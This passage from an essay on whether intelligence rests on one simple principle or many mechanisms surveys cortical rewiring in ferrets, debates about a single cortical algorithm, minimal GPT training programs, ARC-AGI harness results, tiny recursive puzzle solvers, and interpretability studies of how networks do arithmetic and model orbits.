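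Other teams have used models closer to biology. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who let an evolutionary algorithm adjust only the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could control movement without learning. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. But the random sample contained only 65 competent networks, and its connection strengths followed a different distribution, which could explain part of the gap.

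### The rewired ferrets

If different parts of the brain learn in the same way, a genome needs to describe that way only once. Mriganka Sur's team tested that premise in newborn ferrets and published the results in *Nature* in April 2000. They removed the normal input to the part of the brain that relays sound to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the relay, so the auditory cortex received visual signals.

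In a normal visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to edges at similar angles, and groups of these neurons form an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex developed similar groups and a similar but less orderly map.

The team also tested whether the animals could use this cortex to see. They rewired only one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When the team flashed a light where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones using the rewired side, though less sharply than through a normal visual pathway.

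Nielsen called the result astonishing but only limited evidence for common principles, because the tests measured rough aspects of vision. The experiment also involved two sensory areas, so its result might not apply to areas that handle planning or language. The disorder in the map suggests that the auditory cortex had some structure of its own that the new input did not override.

Similarly, in people blind from birth, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

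### One cortical circuit or many

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed a general version of this idea in 1978. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has much the same layers and cell types everywhere. He suggested that it consists of many copies of one kind of small vertical column, each doing the same basic computation. On this view, an area becomes visual or auditory because of what it connects to.

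Minsky, by contrast, concluded from the brain's anatomy that words like "intelligence" refer to complex assemblies of machinery. He wrote that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei (clusters of neurons), "each with significantly different architectural elements and arrangements", and that many of them contribute to different mental activities.

The two claims are partly about different tissue. Mountcastle's covers only the neocortex, whereas many of Minsky's regions are outside it, including the nuclei that control breathing, hunger and sleep. Humans need these distinct mechanisms to stay alive, but it's doubtful that every general intelligence needs them. Other structures outside the neocortex, such as the hippocampus, are harder to discount because they are important for memory. So even if Mountcastle was entirely right, a human mind would still have several mechanisms.

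Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued against a single cortical algorithm in *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014). They wrote that after almost four decades, neuroscientists still didn't agree on whether a standard circuit exists or what it would compute. They proposed that the cortex contains a range of reusable elementary operations, like the basic instructions of a computer chip, and that different areas combine them in different ways. They also argued that deep learning, which resembles the single-algorithm view, had made little progress on reasoning and language. That point no longer holds, but neuroscientists still don't agree about the circuit.

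Recent studies of individual cells provide some evidence for both sides. Tasic and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, compared which genes were active in cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron were present in only one. Jorstad and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all eight areas of the human cortex they examined. The proportions of excitatory classes varied a lot between areas, and the primary visual cortex had some specialized inhibitory neurons.

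The cortex therefore seems to follow a common plan with variations. Knowing the cell types isn't enough to determine what the circuits compute, because slightly different tissues could use the same learning rule and the same tissue could support different operations.

### Specialised modules

Evolutionary psychologists argue from behaviour that the mind has many mechanisms. They expect evolution to have produced a separate mental module for each kind of problem our ancestors repeatedly faced, such as choosing mates and avoiding disease. Part of their evidence is a list of behaviours that every known culture shares. Nielsen gives the examples of music, dance, swear words and the taboo on incest between mother and son.

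Leda Cosmides, who founded the field with Tooby, relied on a reasoning puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. People have to say which cards could break the rule. The answer is D and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter get it right. But if each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19, nearly three quarters correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

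The two puzzles have the same logical form, so a single general reasoner should find them equally easy. Cosmides concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. Other psychologists replied that people learn a general scheme for rules about permission because they meet such rules all the time. The scores fit both explanations, since a learned skill can be as specialized as an innate one.

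The same difficulty affects the evidence from brain areas. Face recognition depends heavily on one small area, and damage to it causes a lasting loss of that ability. Zador cites monkeys that were raised without seeing faces and still preferred them at first sight, but in a 2017 study Arcaro and colleagues found that monkeys raised this way did not develop the usual face areas. Reading also uses roughly the same area in everyone, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a module for it. An area can therefore have the same specialized job in everyone without the genome specifying that job.

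### Messy brains and simple theories

Even if the brain contained hundreds of unrelated mechanisms, defenders of a simple theory could reply that the human brain is only one of many possible minds. A fairly simple theory explains how coastlines form, even though no short equation gives the shape of Norway's. Similarly, a theory of intelligence might describe what all minds have in common, while evolutionary history would explain the details of human brains.

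Nielsen suggested that the differences between the brain regions Minsky described might arise from common principles, and he thought nobody had argued convincingly against that possibility. But nobody has stated those principles either, so the possibility gives little reason to think they exist.

A simple theory of intelligence would also not guarantee a simple mind. Natural selection is a simple idea that explains giraffes, but no one could build a giraffe from it. Similarly, the matrix multiplication methods whose running time grows most slowly with matrix size are far more complicated than the schoolbook method. Evolution favoured brains that respond quickly and use little energy, so some of their complexity may exist to make them fast. A slower mind, or one with more computing power, might not need that complexity.

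## What trained neural networks show

Unlike with a human brain, researchers can remove parts of a neural network's design and train it again to see which parts it needed. They can also count the lines of the program that trains the network and examine the mechanisms that training has produced.

### Nielsen's thousand lines

Nielsen predicted that nobody would find a thousand-line program, in any programming language, that could at least match human thinking. He also doubted that any easily described neural network could do it, though he thought a longer program or a more sophisticated network might.

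Programs that train language models can be much shorter than that. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, published in February 2026 a complete one in 200 lines of Python that needs no other libraries. It learns from 32,000 first names by repeating four steps:

1. Take a name, such as "emma". At each position, the network reads the letters so far and gives a probability to each letter that could come next, and to the name ending there.
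2. Calculate the loss, which is −log(the probability of the correct letter), averaged over the name.
3. Use calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would change the loss.
4. Adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

The loss starts near 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 options, and falls to about 2.37 after a thousand steps. This means the typical probability of the correct letter rises from under 4% to about 9%. Training takes about a minute on a laptop, and the network can then generate new names such as "kamon" and "karai". Karpathy calls the file the full algorithmic content of a GPT, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and says that "everything else is just efficiency".

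Slightly longer programs do much more. Karpathy's earlier *nanoGPT* has two main files of about 300 lines each and reproduces the smallest GPT-2 in about four days on eight graphics processors. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a third Karpathy project, which has around 8,000 lines and covers everything from training to a web page for chatting. The project produces a model that can just about hold a conversation, using about $100 of rented computing.

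A large model's weights and training data are far larger than microgpt's code. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights and learned from 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even at four bits per weight, the weights would take up 6.4 trillion bits. If microgpt's lines average 50 characters, the program takes up 80,000 bits, so the weights are about 80 million times as large. The training text is larger still, at about 130 trillion bits, assuming about four letters per token and one bit per letter.

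The number of lines leaves out the data, the Python interpreter and, for nanoGPT, the large library that does the calculus. Microgpt includes a slow substitute for that library in a few dozen lines. The number of weights can greatly overstate a model's description length, and it doesn't show how many distinct mechanisms the weights contain.

Whether Nielsen's prediction still looks safe depends on what counts as part of the program. Microgpt on its own can't hold a conversation, or even invent a name until it has trained. If the program must include everything the finished system needs, the weights count, as they do on Wyeth's reading of Legg's theorem, and the total far exceeds a thousand lines. If the program may read anything humans have written, the prediction is much less secure, because the core of the training method is only a few hundred lines.

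DeepSeek-V4 is far from minimal, however. It has two mechanisms for using earlier text. One compresses the text and then selects the relevant parts, while the other compresses it much more and uses all of it. The model also divides many of its weights among "experts", so only 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion are active for any one token. To reduce risk, its designers kept many components they had already tested, which they concede made the design "relatively complex". They hope to cut it down to the essentials in future versions. They also adopted two fixes for unstable training without fully understanding why the fixes work.

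Much of this machinery makes the models more efficient to run. When processing a million tokens of text, the larger model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for storing earlier text. That supports Karpathy's claim that production systems keep the same core algorithm. Testing whether the extra parts also make the model more intelligent would require training a minimal program with DeepSeek's data and computing power, which would be expensive.

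DeepSeek's later training stages also combine specialization with generality. The company first trained separate experts in mathematics, coding, following instructions and other areas. Each of these experts was a whole model, not a group of weights inside one. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate them all, and this is the model users get.

### The software around a model

A model also needs software, called a harness, to pass it information and carry out its decisions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, published very different scores for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses.

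ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. Humans can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

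| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as clear when comparing runs at the same setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

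OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol improved once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

These results show that counting a model's weights can miss something important. They don't show that the missing part is complicated, since the difference came from two settings, both forms of memory. People would also play badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move and had to rely on their notes.

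Astra built some of its own machinery as it played. In the Standard harness, it recorded the games in a compressed notation that listed where objects were, how long each moving part was, and which actions to take in what order. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a navigation program, added combat rules, then modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the kind of ensemble that generates narrow methods as needed, because Astra wrote the specialized programs itself and no designer supplied them.

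### Very small networks that solve puzzles

Two projects from 2025 tested how small a system could be and still solve the earlier ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has two attempts to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a clear case of replacing length with running time. The network has two layers and about 7 million weights. It keeps a current answer and separate working notes. In each round it updates the notes six times, using the question, the answer and the old notes, and then updates the answer once. It does three rounds per step for up to 16 steps, so information passes through the two layers up to 336 times, as if the network had 672 layers.

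The design simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which used two larger networks running at different speeds, a choice justified with arguments about the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the simplifications on very hard Sudoku puzzles, using 1,000 for training and 423,000 for testing.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| With two networks instead of one | 82.4% |
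| With four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| With the answer and the notes merged | 71.9% |
| Learning from only the last part of each round | 56.5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |

Adding weights or a second network made the results worse, probably because the network had too little data and memorized it. But removing a part didn't always help. The version without attention, the mechanism by which each position in a transformer draws on the others, did best on Sudoku but solved none of the test mazes. A version with attention solved 85.3% of the mazes. The best design depended on the task, and a person had to choose it.

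The version with attention did better on the ARC puzzles than several language models many thousands of times its size. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, lists the work as the winner of the top paper award.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with about 76,000 weights. They described it in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). It has no training set at all. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network can reproduce the grids in that puzzle. The quantity it tries to minimize is roughly

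bits needed to specify the network's input + bits needed to correct the network's output.

CompressARC's network produces a grid for the missing answer, which becomes its guess. Like Solomonoff induction, CompressARC is biased toward short explanations. But it adjusts only one small network, so it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It could fill in gaps and connect dots with lines, but it failed at counting, planning and repeating an operation many times.

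| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | n/a |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unpublished | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok-4 with custom software | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | unpublished | 98.5% | n/a |

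The scores don't all come from the same set of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. The figure for Astra is OpenAI's own. The small systems beat some of the large ones in 2025 but are now far behind.

The weight counts also understate how much the small systems learn. Besides its weights, the Tiny Recursive Model learns a list of 512 numbers for each version of each puzzle, which identifies the puzzle it is working on. Jolicoeur-Martineau used 960 puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 and made about 1,000 versions of each by rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids and swapping colours. The lists therefore contain about 490 million numbers, roughly 70 times the number of weights. The network must also train on a puzzle's example pairs before it can attempt the answer, and training on all the puzzles took about three days on four powerful processors.

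The extra versions also contain human knowledge, because someone had to realize that a rule usually still holds when the grid is rotated. CompressARC has this knowledge built into its network, which treats rotated, reflected and recoloured grids alike. The network also has special layers for passing information along rows, columns and diagonals, so CompressARC isn't a simple learner that starts with no information about grids either.

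### Why the puzzles do not settle the question

Solving ARC puzzles takes some ability to handle unfamiliar rules, which is part of general intelligence. The small systems apply this ability only within one format. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for Sudoku, for mazes and for each set of ARC puzzles, and none of them could follow a sentence of English. The method also gives a single answer to each question, so it doesn't suit tasks like writing a letter, which have many acceptable answers.

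Astra can do far more than solve puzzles, and its score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of general intelligence than a puzzle score because the games require exploration. In the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls this result effectively human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra a general intelligence. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended.

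The most general system in the table is also the one outsiders know least about, which is a further problem for the argument about complexity. The small networks show that a few million weights can be enough for some abstract reasoning, but not how the number of weights or mechanisms would have to grow if one system had to do everything.

### A network that learned one compact algorithm

Counting the mechanisms in a trained network requires working out what its weights do. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network learned modular addition, in which the count starts again after reaching a limit, as it does on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network used the numbers 0 to 112, and the count returned to 0 after 112.

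The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized these but got the others wrong. Thousands of training rounds later, it began to get the others right as well, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. By then it was using a single method:

1. Turn each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represent the angle by its sine and cosine. Do this for a few different values of k.
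2. Combine the sines and cosines of the two numbers to get those of the total angle, as in the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and add up the scores for the different values of k.

The right answer scores 1 for every k, because the angle in the last formula is then zero or a whole number of turns. With k = 1 alone, the next number up would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two answers clearly. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

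These five waves accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The network did much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five, but slightly better when they removed everything else from the output, so the remainder seems to have been mostly noise or leftover memorization.

The network had over 200,000 weights, but a programmer could write its algorithm in about ten lines, so the number of weights was a very poor measure of the algorithm's complexity. The network learned this algorithm through an ordinary training procedure with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, it kept memorizing.

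But such networks can learn other algorithms too. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the design could produce a different method for the same sums, and that some networks used several methods side by side. Modular addition also has a neat solution available to any learner that can represent circles, while most of what people say and do probably has no solution that neat.

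### How language models add

The evidence on ordinary addition in language models is less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied four models with between 6 billion and 70 billion weights. Their main technique for finding the components that an answer depended on was to run a model on one sum, replace one component's activity with its activity from another sum, and see whether the answer changed.

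The researchers found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each relevant layer were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Each of these neurons followed a partial rule. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might respond because the answer lies between 150 and 180, another because the answer is even, and another because of the last digits of the two numbers. No single rule gives the answer, but each makes some answers more likely, and 158 gets the most support. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

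"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (Nikankin et al., 2024) studied how language models do arithmetic and matched roughly nine in ten of the most important neurons to a recognizable type of rule. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum hurt performance more than disabling the same number of other important neurons. In one model, examined at several stages of training, the rules appeared early and stayed. The model never replaced them with a general method, whereas a network trained on modular addition did eventually learn one.

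Kantamneni and Tegmark came to a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied how three models, some of them the same, add two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that a model represents each number as a point on a kind of spiral, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The point's position along the line gives the number's rough size, and its position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit.

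To test this, they replaced a model's internal representation of a number with the closest point on such a spiral. The model still tended to get the sum right, and did so more often than when a standard method compressed the representation to the same number of values. They argued that the models add by turning these circles, much as the small network did, but they couldn't determine exactly how a model combines the two spirals. One of the models, GPT-J, got only about 80% of the sums right even without the replacement, so a full account would also have to explain its errors.

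The hundreds of partial rules found by looking at neurons one at a time may describe the same machinery as the few circles and a line found by looking at how a whole layer represents numbers. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a wave that repeats every two numbers, and a neuron that responds to answers ending in 3 follows one that repeats every ten. The number of mechanisms the model has for addition would then depend on how one divides up that machinery.

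Both studies examined how older models do short sums. People learn a procedure in school that works for numbers of any length, and a bag of heuristics doesn't obviously do the same. But current models can also work through a long sum in writing or use a calculator, so fast calculation inside the network is only one of their methods.

### Tracing circuits in Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that examined a wider range of tasks in a model people used, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a model hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using up to 30 million "features", each of which usually responds to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They could then diagram which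 features led to a particular answer, and test the diagram by changing features in the original model.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model also activated features for "rabbit" before it began writing a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it", and then wrote the line to end with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it ended the line with "habit" instead.

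For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That description was wrong, which is a reason not to rely on a model's account of its own method when counting mechanisms.

Some features were very general. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites were active, and different features then determined the language of the answer. A model that had learned each language separately would have needed three versions of the same mechanism.

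The method has severe limits. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from that quarter. In tests on a smaller model, the imitation chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The diagrams also don't explain how the model decides which earlier words to pay attention to. A researcher needed several hours to understand the circuits for even a short prompt. Nobody can yet use the circuits from a few dozen prompts to estimate how many different circuits the whole model contains.

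Separate pathways also have to exchange their results. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence for a shared workspace. In the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of the mind, a workspace is a limited common store that makes information available to many specialized processes. Such a workspace would supply the common format that Tooby thought a collection of programs needs. It would be one mechanism, but it could serve a handful of processes or thousands.

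### Accurate predictions without the simple law

Nielsen's favourite example of a simple explanation was Newton's theory of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would find that theory. They trained a transformer with about 100 million weights on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It learned to predict very accurately where the planets would go next.

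A physicist who predicts orbits with Newton's law can use the same law to calculate the force on a planet. If the network had organized its knowledge around that law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict forces. The researchers gave it a little further training on forces and had it predict the rest, but its predictions were badly wrong. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula.

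The network seems to have learned many rules of thumb that work for particular kinds of orbit. The team found something similar in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It tended to treat two positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves, which is enough for predicting the next move but not for understanding the board. Three leading language models of the time also failed to apply Newton's law when given some of the forces and asked to predict the rest, although their training data certainly covered the law.

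Training can therefore produce a complicated mechanism even when a simple one exists and would work better. This makes a trained network's complexity weaker evidence that complexity is necessary, because training may have missed a simpler solution. It also casts doubt on the expectation that a simple learner will discover simple principles unaided. The small network learned its compact algorithm when training strongly favoured small weights and there was very little to learn, while the planetary network could reduce its errors almost to zero without learning Newtonian mechanics.

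A critic could say that the test is too strict, because it checks for one world model that the researchers chose in advance. A network might have a good model of orbits that doesn't include force. Intelligent astronomers also predicted the planets' positions well for centuries before Newton, using tables and epicycles.
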